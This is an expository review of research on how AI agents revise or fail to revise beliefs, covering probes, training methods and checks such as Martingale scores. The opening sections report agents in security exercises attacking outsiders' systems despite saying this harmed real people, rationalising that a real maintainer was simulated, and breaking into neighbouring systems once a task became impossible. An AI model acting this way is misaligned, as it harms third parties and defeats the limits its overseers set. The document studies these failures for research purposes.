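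1. They stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and replaced the history with the kind of summary that agents normally work from.
2. They added up to 16 edits to the summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
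4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead of answering, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits.

The edits corrected the model's answers but did not reduce the attacks, which suggests that a false belief about the maintainer was not their only cause. Assistants that recognised a user's broken leg and still planned a bicycle commute also failed to act on what they knew, but here the model ignored a risk to somebody other than the user.

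Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, but the other 22 show that it could read the summary and act on it. It followed an explicit prohibition far more reliably than it concluded from the facts that it should not attack. Opus 4.7 had likewise responded to a ban on access but not to proof that the company was real.

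Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also seemed more aware that it might be in an alignment test, so its restraint may not carry over to real work.

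### What the replays leave open

A model's answer to a direct question may not reveal what it believed while it was working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Asking about harm makes the model consider something it might otherwise never have thought about. The copy that answered correctly may therefore have considered harm when the copy that attacked had not.

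In some of its attacks, Mythos 5 also still claimed that the maintainer was simulated, even after the edits contradicted this. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it barely helps distinguish an AI maintainer from a human one.

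All the invalid justifications favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they lacked the information about training that could confirm it. If they are right, the false belief was partly a result of the decision to continue, and correcting it would achieve little because the model would find another reason.

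The replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected this too often, but they consider the problem minor for Mythos 5. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, even though it said in its reasoning more often that the internet services were real than that they were simulated.

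None of this establishes what happened in Anthropic's incidents, where a model's view of its situation sometimes made a large difference. One plain statement that a system was live stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The 16 edits at AISI included statements just as plain, but the model ignored them.

The placement of Anthropic's statement and AISI's edits may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result, immediately before the model's next step. AISI put its edits in a long summary that also described the plan, and the model then worked for many turns. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed the reminder. Testing the same sentence in both positions would test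 this explanation directly.

### When the task becomes impossible

Two of Anthropic's incidents began with a change that made the original plan useless. In one, an unreleased research model was partway through an exercise when the practice machine shut down, because the organisers had set the machine to run for only 24 hours. The target had disappeared, as holes do in Tileworld, but the model had no other target to turn to. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into neighbouring systems belonging to other people.

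The model had noticed the change immediately but had no approved way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the run with instructions that allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty, in every replay it gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown. When the replay started later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission to stop seems to work best before an agent has found something else to try.

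The other incident supports this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to end it. The command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it attacked a third party's systems. Someone who saw only the attacks might wrongly conclude that the agent could not abandon its plan.

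Believing that the environment was real made more difference to the research model's behaviour than to that of Mythos 5 at AISI. In the original run, the research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. The model seldom concluded by itself that the environment was real, but when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that it was, the model backed off every time. It backed off in 14% of replays with a neutral opening and in none that opened with a statement that everything was simulated.

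These rates don't indicate how often agents replan in ordinary work. In the exercises, the models had one goal and were instructed to break into things, whereas an agent booking a trip can usually look for another flight if one is cancelled.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

A much simpler setting allows closer measurement. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze but none of its earlier moves, reasoned in writing, and chose one of four directions.

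The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small programs trained to read facts, such as the agent's position, from the model's internal activity. They estimated how much the model valued each position by finding the values that best explained its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They then calculated:

belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

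Both expected values use the agent's estimated beliefs, so an agent that is wrong about its position has no gap if it makes the best move given those beliefs. Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent believes it is at A and a 30% chance that it believes it is at B. Going up is worth 3 from A and 0 from B, and going left is worth 1 from A and 2 from B. Going up has an expected value of 2.1 and going left has an expected value of 1.3, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.8.

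When Okcu and colleagues forced the model to move without reasoning first, the average gap between its moves and its estimated beliefs was 0.467. With reasoning, the gap fell to 0.268, even though the estimated beliefs became vaguer. After reasoning, the probes were exactly right on 13.1% of positions they had not seen in training, down from 34.8% before.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately, to see when its decision settled. On average, the preferred move changed six times, with the last change about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision, its preference had nearly always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier.

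The model seldom changed its preferred move because it had corrected a belief about its current state. Okcu and colleagues asked it six questions about that state before and after 682 changes of preferred move. At least one answer went from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only 14 cases. They also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and walked into it anyway.

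The model often changed its move even after settling on one. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that its second-favourite move was correct, it switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. The sentence offered no evidence, so the switching is closer to giving way too easily than to revising well.

The experiment most relevant to stale judgments gave a model the maze from one decision and the reasoning from another. Although the model could see the whole current maze, it gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that went with the transplanted reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen in that maze. Old reasoning can apparently outweigh current evidence, at least in a small model that has to answer immediately.

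Okcu and colleagues acknowledge limits to their measurements. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so it does not directly reveal a belief. The values are inferred from behaviour and may not be the model's own. They deserve particular caution because they predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29% before it, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. The measurements distinguish having information from acting consistently with it, but they do not identify the cause of any particular failure. Attempts to steer the model by editing its internal activity mostly failed, which does not prove that the edited information was unused. The maze also never changed unexpectedly, so the study examines how the model turns beliefs into actions, not whether it notices change.

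### Separating a wrong belief from disregard of a right one

AISI gives the same evidence to a model that resumes its task and to one that answers a question, which is a good start. A fuller experiment could use a harmless task, which would also give the agent less reason to suspect that its morals are being tested. Suppose an agent is deleting old files from a folder that nobody uses. Halfway through, a message in its results shows that a colleague has started working there.

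| Test | If the agent has not taken in the change | If it knows and disregards it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a copy whether anyone uses the folder | It says no | It says yes |
| Make the agent write down who uses the folder before each deletion | It stops once it writes the right answer | It writes the right answer and deletes anyway |

A third test would tell a fresh agent about the colleague before it starts. If that agent leaves the files alone but an agent told halfway through the job keeps deleting them, the work already done probably explains the difference. If both delete the files, the agent may not treat the colleague as a reason to stop. The experiment should also vary whether the agent can stop without penalty and how many turns pass between the message and the next deletion.

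The researchers would need to match the belief with the action in each run, because averages may not show whether the agent acts on what it believes. For example, an agent might write "in use" in 50 of 100 runs and "unused" in the other 50, and delete the files in 50 runs overall. If 45 of those deletions follow "unused" and five follow "in use", the agent mostly acts on its beliefs, and better evidence should help. If 25 follow each, its belief makes no difference to whether it deletes the files.

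## Can belief revision be trained?

Several research groups have trained language models to revise their beliefs, and each group's method worked on the task it trained for. It is less certain that the skill transfers to other tasks. For example, a model that has learned to rule out possible faults in a circuit may or may not recognize that a user with a broken leg has stopped cycling to work.

### When instructions are enough

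Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training, so researchers usually try it first. For BeliefTrack, their test with number rules and faulty circuits, Xu and colleagues wrote a detailed prompt instructing the model to keep a list of valid evidence and check every hypothesis against it on each turn. If the user corrected a piece of evidence, the model was to delete the old version and readmit any hypothesis that only the deleted evidence had excluded.

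This is the right procedure, but describing it helped little. Qwen3.5-9B's failure rate after a correction rose from 60% to 69% on the number game and hardly changed on the circuits. With only 100 test cases, the rise could be due to chance. The older Qwen2.5-7B improved, but it still failed at least 80% of the time on both tasks.

Prompts worked better for Jhaveri and colleagues, who wanted models to look for evidence against their own guesses in Wason's number game. They borrowed two techniques that psychologists had developed for people:

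- Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one property of the last numbers it tried and propose numbers that are opposite in that respect. After three odd numbers, for example, it might try three even ones.
- Dual-Goal asks for two rules, one for "DAX" numbers and one for "MED" numbers. The MED numbers are simply those that break the DAX rule, so the model hears "MED" where it would otherwise have heard "no".

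The Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among six models that reasoned at length before answering. Among five models that answered directly, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

The difference may arise because Think-in-Opposites asks for one easy step that the model would not otherwise have taken, while the BeliefTrack instruction describes a long procedure that the model must carry out without error. A model that misreads a table of predictions will probably misread it with or without the instruction.

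### Rewarding the right list of hypotheses

Xu and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, using a program instead of human raters to score the answers. It works like this:

1. The model sees the whole history of a puzzle up to one turn. The turn brings either a correction or new evidence that changes nothing.
2. It writes eight answers, each listing the hypotheses that it considers still possible.
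3. A program compares each list with the correct one and calculates a reward.
4. Training makes the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and the others less likely.

The reward is the overlap between the two lists:

reward = hypotheses in both lists ÷ hypotheses in at least one list

Suppose a correction leaves only hypothesis B. An answer of {B} earns 1, {A, B} earns 1/2, and {A} earns nothing. The partial credit is useful because the training compares the eight answers with each other. If only exact matches earned a reward and all eight answers were wrong, they would all score zero, and training could not favor the partly correct ones. When Xu and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the two models' average failure rates across all the tests ended at 25% and 31%, compared with 15% and 18% with partial credit.

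The table gives the rates of failure after a correction. The test puzzles used rules and faults that had not come up in training.

| Model and test | Before training | Instruction only | Trained on the number game | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, number game | 98% | 80% | 2% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, circuits | 98% | 87.9% | 28.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, number game | 60% | 69% | 8% | 34% |
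| Qwen3.5-9B, circuits | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% | 15.9% |

Training on the number game helped a lot with circuits. The test is scored strictly, so a rate of 28.3% could mean that only about one run in ten went wrong. Training on circuits helped less with the number game, especially for the older model, and it isn't clear why.

The models also became better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although the training puzzles contained none. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the number game, such remarks spoiled its right answers in 35% of the circuit cases, down from 95%. Scores on standard tests of maths and general knowledge hardly changed, so the models do not seem to have lost older skills.

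Some of the improvement may have come from the model reporting its beliefs better. When Xu and colleagues asked an untrained model to rank the hypotheses, it sometimes put a correct one first and then left it out of its answer. Training made this mismatch less common.

However, the reward applies only to what the model writes down, and a system also has to act on it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studied agents that write down their current belief as they work. When these agents had enough evidence and still answered wrongly, their written belief had usually already ruled out the right answer. Their answers contradicted a correct written belief at most once per model. For tasks like these, better beliefs should therefore lead to better answers. The security tests in which Mythos 5 attacked people it had recognised as real suggest that this will not always happen.

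### Steering an untrained model

Xu and colleagues also tried to get the effect of training without changing the model's weights. They collected number-game cases that the untrained model got wrong and the trained one got right, and recorded both models' internal activity at one layer just before the answer. They averaged the differences to find the direction in which training had shifted the model's activity. Then they added a multiple of it to the untrained model's activity and let the model answer.

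This steering removed 92% of the failures after corrections on the number game but only 24% on circuits. The other two kinds of error showed a similar gap.

Steering was at a disadvantage on the second task because the direction came entirely from the number game. The direction probably captured some things specific to that game, such as how to check whether three numbers fit a rule, which don't help with a circuit. The researchers had also tried many layers and strengths on the number game, kept the best combination, and used it on circuits without adjustment.

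The 92% is also inflated because it comes from the same examples the researchers used to choose the layer and strength. The 24% is therefore a better guide to what the two tasks have in common. It suggests that the model contains something general about belief revision, but most of what steering transferred was specific to the game.

### Learning from an ideal assistant's guesses

Unlike the puzzles in BeliefTrack, most judgments about people have no definite answer, so a model must learn to keep several possibilities in mind at once. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated flight-booking service.

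In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user wanted. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This makes 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences at all. The model has to infer these preferences from the user's choices.

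A program can solve this problem exactly. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice, which here means ruling out every user who would have chosen differently. This ideal assistant picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scored 37% after both one round and five, while guessing would score 33%. People reached 47%. Prompting the models to reason step by step, using a purely numerical format and extending the task from five rounds to 30 made no meaningful difference.

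The researchers then trained models to imitate one of two teachers. The first knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The second was the ideal assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. These are Gemma's final scores:

| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| The ideal assistant's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

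The teacher that made mistakes worked better, including for the Llama and Qwen models. In the first round, the all-knowing teacher might recommend a ten-hour flight with two stops because the user likes long journeys. Nothing in the conversation shows that preference, so the model can't learn how to arrive at the answer. The ideal assistant bases its guess only on evidence that the model can also see. With enough correct answers, the unpredictable part might average out and the model might eventually learn the same lesson, but it seems to learn faster from guesses.

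In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate two of these models' beliefs about the user, then applied a formula to those beliefs to calculate the best flight. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant from 69% to 78% for the model trained on correct answers, so that model held information about the user that it was not using. Agreement rose only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses.

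The researchers also replaced the beliefs inside each model and checked whether its recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not. The model trained on guesses was right 77% of the time, while the other was right 52% of the time, close to chance. Training on the right kind of example can apparently make a model's actions follow its beliefs more closely, at least for a small model on a simulated flight-booking task.

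The hotel and shopping results are the main evidence that the skill transfers. The hotel task is nearly the flight task with different labels, but the shopping task uses descriptions of real products and is considerably messier. Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with 500 people in place of simulated users. The untrained models did well with people from the start because most people like cheap flights, but only the trained models improved over the rounds. Two of the researchers, Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), call the result "adaptive agents capable of cross-domain reasoning" in their summary, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

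That description gives too much credit, since every one of these tasks asks the model to infer a fixed preference from a series of choices. The simulated users never change their minds, and the ideal assistant assumes they won't. Once it has ruled out a preference for short flights, no later choice can bring that preference back. The analyst who ignores the age of a record on a depot likewise assumes that nothing has changed. A model that imitated the ideal assistant perfectly would serve a user badly if a new job or a new baby changed their preferences.

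A different teacher could correct this. Suppose that users have a 3% chance of acquiring new preferences between rounds. The ideal assistant would then adjust its beliefs before each round:

new chance of a preference = 0.97 × its chance after the last round + 0.03 × its chance at the start

The assistant would never give a preference a probability of zero, so later choices could raise that probability again. Training models on the assistant's guesses would teach them to update when the world changes, as well as to learn about a world that stays the same.

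### Using the model's own answer to the full problem

Bayesian teaching needs a program that can calculate the ideal guess. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, use the model itself as the standard. Models often solve a problem when they see all of it at once and fail when the facts arrive over several messages, as Laban and Hayashi found. The answer to the full problem can therefore serve as an "anchor" for the answer in conversation. (The word has a good sense here, unlike in the experiments with random numbers.)

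Chen and colleagues split school maths problems into several messages and kept the conversations in which the model did worse than it would have with a single prompt. The model then wrote several final replies to each conversation. A reply earned 1 point if its answer was correct, plus a smaller bonus for the anchor:

anchor score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the original model would have given the reply's first token if it had seen the full problem in one prompt, p₂ is the same for the second token, and so on. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. If a quarter of the tokens instead have a probability of 0.1, because the reply builds on an earlier mistake, the score falls to about 0.48. The reward thus favours replies the model might have written if the earlier conversation had never happened.

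One of their tests comes close to a stale classification. The user states a problem with some wrong numbers and corrects them in later messages, so the model's first answer is reasonable until the corrections arrive. These are the success rates:

| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | Anchor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 84% | 82% |
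| Qwen3-4B | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 62% | 64% |

Most of the gain came from ordinary training on conversations of this kind, and the anchor added little. The anchor helped more when the user supplied facts gradually without correcting any. On those problems, Qwen3-4B improved from 77% to 84% with the ordinary reward and to 90% with the anchor.

The skill also carried over to programming, which the training did not include. Qwen3-4B's success rate on programs specified over several messages rose from 37% to 55%. The other three models gained between 4 and 7 points.

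More important for stale judgments, the training seems to have made the models more selective about when to change an answer, which is much better than a general readiness to change. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the model's previous reply. Before training, the answers followed it about equally closely whether the conversation had gone well or badly. Afterwards, they still followed it closely in good conversations but less so in bad ones.

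A version without any reward for correct answers did about as well as the full method. This is promising because few real conversations have known correct answers to train on. But the method still needs a single prompt that contains all the current facts and none of the outdated ones. The researchers could write that prompt because they had planted the errors. In a real conversation, somebody must first realise that a broken leg rules out cycling, and the method does not teach a model to do that.

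### Training a model to look for contrary evidence

These three methods give the model its evidence, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train models to find evidence themselves. They had a model play the number game with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and recorded its reasoning and the numbers it chose to test. They then trained the same model to make those choices without the prompt. The 72,000 training examples came from both won and lost games because the aim was to teach a way of testing rather than a set of answers.

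After training, the models found the rule about as often as they had with the prompt. They also improved on a task in which the player places objects on a machine and works out which of them switch it on, though the prompt still worked better than the training on that task.

A third test used hard competition maths problems. When the model answered incorrectly, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set and 40% in another, compared with 33% and 30% for the original. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

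These retries are weaker evidence of good belief revision than they seem. The model was told it was wrong only when it was, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a model that abandoned its answer whenever it was challenged would not have been penalized. The result shows that the trained model explores more alternatives after being correctly told it is wrong, but not how it would respond if its answer were right and it was told otherwise.

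### Learning to ignore people

Four different methods, on very different tasks, all produced some transfer, so belief revision may be a general skill that models can practise on puzzles and then use anywhere. But the puzzles specify what counts as evidence, which makes recognising it much too easy.

BeliefTrack's instructions for the number game include the sentence "Do not revise old evidence unless the host explicitly issues a correction." That rule is sensible for a puzzle but not for an assistant. The user with the broken leg never issues a correction, and neither does a nurse who mentions that her shift at the old depot starts at six. The test also counts confident assertions as noise, but if the nurse says she is certain the building is a clinic, that is evidence, because she works there.

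*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) illustrates how training can build in such a rule. It adds a user remark favoring a wrong answer to an ordinary question, then trains the model to respond as it did to the question alone. This is fine for "What is 2+2?", but the users in these examples are never right, so a model could succeed by learning to disregard users' opinions entirely.

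Experiments suggest that training a model to resist empty objections can also make it resist evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On a fact-checking task, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to such objections 33 percentage points less often. But when it had started with a wrong answer and received a note containing real evidence, it corrected itself 54 points less often. On maths problems, a version trained to accept evidence corrected itself 15 points more often, but it also gave in to empty objections 12 points more often.

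Training on both kinds of example at once solved the problem for Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking. But it failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. Even before any of this training, the models corrected themselves less often when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion, by 7 to 15 points on average.

Stronger models show a similar link. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* measured how often models changed an answer to match a claim that was correct half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the claim 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% and 27% of the time. A test using only users' claims would not have shown that Opus 5 resisted sources described as reliable almost as much as it resisted users. Prompts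 that warned models against deferring to users also made them less likely to follow other sources.

The same study looked for a cause inside two older open models. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights.

It may be possible to train models to resist wrong suggestions without making them reject right ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with a simulated user tentatively suggesting the right answer. It compared two kinds of training meant to reduce sycophancy. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of the suggestions. Models trained with the paper's own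 method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65% to 80% and still resisted wrong suggestions well. The user gave no evidence, so it isn't obvious that a model should have accepted every suggestion.

### A convincing test of transfer

A good test would train a model only on puzzles and then give it conversations in which nobody labels the evidence. Suppose the model helps to maintain a list of buildings, one of which it has recorded as a depot. It might receive any of these messages:

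| What the user does | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Sends a dated notice that the depot has moved | Change the record |
| Says the record is wrong, without a reason | Become less sure, and ask why |
| Asks for the building to be left out of today's report | Leave it out, but keep the record |
| Mentions in passing that a relative had an operation there | Check whether the building has changed use |
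| Praises the model's work on the list | Keep the record |

The third row is included because the user can decide what the report says but cannot change the facts. A model that treats every request as a correction will introduce errors into the record, while one that responds only to evidence will ignore the request.

Each message should also come from different sources and in different tones. A dated notice is equally good evidence whether the person who sends it is polite or furious, so a change in tone should make no difference. The researchers would then need to compare the same model before and after training, and report its response to good evidence separately from its response to pressure. These invented results show why:

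| | Changes the record when it should | Changes the record when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% |
| After method A | 35% | 5% |
| After method B | 75% | 20% |

For an organisation worried about stale records, only method B is an improvement. The model trained with method A misses nearly two thirds of the changes it should make, more than it missed before training. Method A would still score better on a test of resistance to pressure. It would also score better on the likelihood ratio, since the model is seven times as likely to change a record when the evidence warrants it as when it doesn't, compared with about four times for method B.

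The test should end by asking the model to do something that depends on the record, such as planning a delivery, because the model may describe the building correctly but still plan as if nothing had changed. Much of the material already exists: *STALE* has implied changes and everyday requests, and the fact-checking experiment has matched messages with and without evidence. Running the puzzle-trained models on both would be an easy first step. The most persuasive result would be that a model trained only on circuits and number rules then noticed more of the passing remarks and gave in to fewer of the empty objections.

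## How can belief revision be checked in a system in use?

In most of the tests so far, a researcher or a program knew the right answer. An organisation that runs a real system seldom knows which of the system's judgments are out of date, since it would correct them if it did. It can still look for suspicious patterns in how judgments change, compare them with the judgments of another copy of the system, or recheck some of them against current facts. Each check misses some errors, and a system that never revises anything can pass several of these checks.

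### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

If you expect to be more confident tomorrow than you are today, you already have a reason to be more confident now. The possible rises and falls in a rational belief should therefore average to zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

In the depot example, the analyst is 74% sure of the old record and is about to look for patients at the door. Patients are present at 80% of converted buildings and 4% of real depots. The analyst has a 24% chance of seeing patients, which would lower their confidence to 12%, and a 76% chance of seeing none, which would raise it to 93%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by their chances, is 74%, the same as the analyst's confidence before looking.

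The economist William Nordhaus applied this idea to forecasters decades ago. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends it, showing how to test a series of forecasts about one fixed event using only the revisions. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the idea into a measure for language models. They collect a model's beliefs on many questions and fit a straight line:

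change in belief = M × current belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and for a rational reasoner it should be close to zero. Here are two invented systems that start with the same beliefs about four buildings:

| Current belief that the building is a depot | System A's next belief | System B's next belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 26% |
| 40% | 38% | 42% |
| 60% | 62% | 58% |
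| 80% | 86% | 74% |

System A's beliefs change by −6, −2, +2 and +6 points. Each extra 10 points of current belief goes with 2 more points of change, so M is 0.2. System A becomes surer of whatever it already thought, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. System B's M is −0.2. It keeps moving away from its earlier beliefs, which suggests that they were too extreme. In practice, four buildings would be too few to draw conclusions from, because the evidence might have happened to favour the initial beliefs, but such luck should even out over hundreds of questions.

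He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on debatable opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. The score averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.1, a belief of 90% rises 4 percentage points more per reasoning step than a belief of 50%, and the bias can build up over many steps.

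DeepSeek R1 showed the least entrenchment. Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment, and none of the scores for debates about forecasts differed clearly from zero. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong made almost no difference.

All three negative scores came from paper reviews in which the prompt ordered the model to argue only for its existing belief. That instruction should have produced the most entrenchment, so a low score does not guarantee that a model is open to revising its beliefs. The models may have started so close to certainty that their beliefs had little room to become more extreme.

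Forecasts were less accurate in the combinations where the score was further from zero, which is the main evidence that it measures something useful. He and colleagues did not show the same for paper reviews, where acceptance decisions are a noisy standard. They also studied how beliefs changed during reasoning, not how models responded to new evidence from outside. Their results therefore show models becoming convinced of a view through their own reasoning, which is only one way a judgment can become stale.

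### What the Martingale Score misses

Calculating the score requires estimates of a model's beliefs. He et al. had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimate its belief after every step. These estimates contain random errors. If one estimate happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower even if the belief has not changed. This noise lowers the score and can make a rational system appear to over-react.

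*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* demonstrated this with a simulated ideal reasoner. Its true score was zero, but noisy readings gave −0.035. The paper corrects the bias by using the reading from one step earlier, whose error affects neither the current reading nor the change that follows:

corrected M = covariance of the change with the previous reading ÷ covariance of the current reading with the previous reading

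The corrected score was 0.002, which is not clearly different from zero. The paper's finding that models over-reacted to new experimental results still held after this correction. This finding doesn't contradict the positive scores of He and colleagues, whose models were mostly reasoning about information they already had. Random noise is also unlikely to explain those positive scores, since it moves scores in the negative direction.

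A more serious problem for stale classifications is that a system that never revises its beliefs gets a perfect score of zero, because all its changes are zero and the line is flat. A perfect score can therefore mean either perfect revision or no revision. Anyone who uses the score should also report how often the system's beliefs changed when relevant evidence came in.

The score also assumes that the answer to the question stays the same, which is true of "Was this building a depot on 1 March?" but not of "Is it a depot?" If 3% of depots change use each year and none change back, a good system should lower its belief by 3% of its value every year without any news, which gives a score of −0.03. A system that ignores the passage of time gets a perfect score of zero. To avoid penalising the better system, the checker should ask about a fixed date or allow for the expected decline before calculating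 each change.

### Shuffling the evidence

A checker can detect an error without knowing the correct verdict by giving the system the same evidence in two different orders. If the two verdicts are incompatible, at least one of them is wrong.

Feng, Lu and colleagues tried this on medical diagnosis in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026). They split 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. The researchers then shuffled the observations that came before the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. This changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases across the nine models they tested.

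Some of those changes are not signs of bad reasoning, because models often committed to an answer before the evidence was sufficient and so may have relied on different facts in the two orders. But outcomes also differed in many cases where a model waited long enough to see the same evidence in both orders. At that point, it gave the ten diagnoses similar probabilities in both orders. The order seems to have affected what the models did more than what they believed, so comparing only stated probabilities would have missed much of the problem.

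Models' answers also vary for trivial reasons. Feng and colleagues added either a repeated observation or an irrelevant remark, neither of which contained anything new, and the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. An organisation should therefore run the original order several times first to learn how much disagreement to expect without shuffling.

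In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a sham treatment cut the effect of order from 41.8 to 16.0 percentage points in one model and from 26.7 to 11.7 in another. A company that reorganised its prompts and saw a similar improvement might wrongly credit the reorganisation. Better models may need less help, since *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models were generally less sensitive than other models to the order of conflicting evidence.

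When the world may have changed, the checker can shuffle the order of the evidence but has to keep the dates attached, because a photograph from 2026 should count for more than one from 2016 whichever the model receives first. Like the Martingale Score, this check cannot detect a system that ignores all new evidence, since such a system will reach the same verdict in every order.

### Asking a fresh copy

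A checker can use a fresh copy of the model to detect whether a system is ignoring new evidence. The checker gives the copy everything the original has received except the original's own judgments, then compares the verdicts of the two.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, did this with 48 school maths problems that arrived over four to nine messages. One copy of each model saw the full conversation, and another saw only the user's messages. These are their success rates on the final message:

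| Model | With its own earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance. In 39 cases across the three models, only one copy succeeded, and in 34 of those it was the fresh one. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to review a judgment, but not to replace it automatically. The gain also depends on the task, since Huang and colleagues found that hiding a model's earlier replies often made little difference in ordinary chats.

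Asking the original model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree would be cheaper, but it can be badly misleading, because a model that has adopted a wrong figure can reason from it fluently and consistently. In a second study, Şenol had models keep track of things such as budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, while the similarity of its reasoning across repeated attempts rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is identical.

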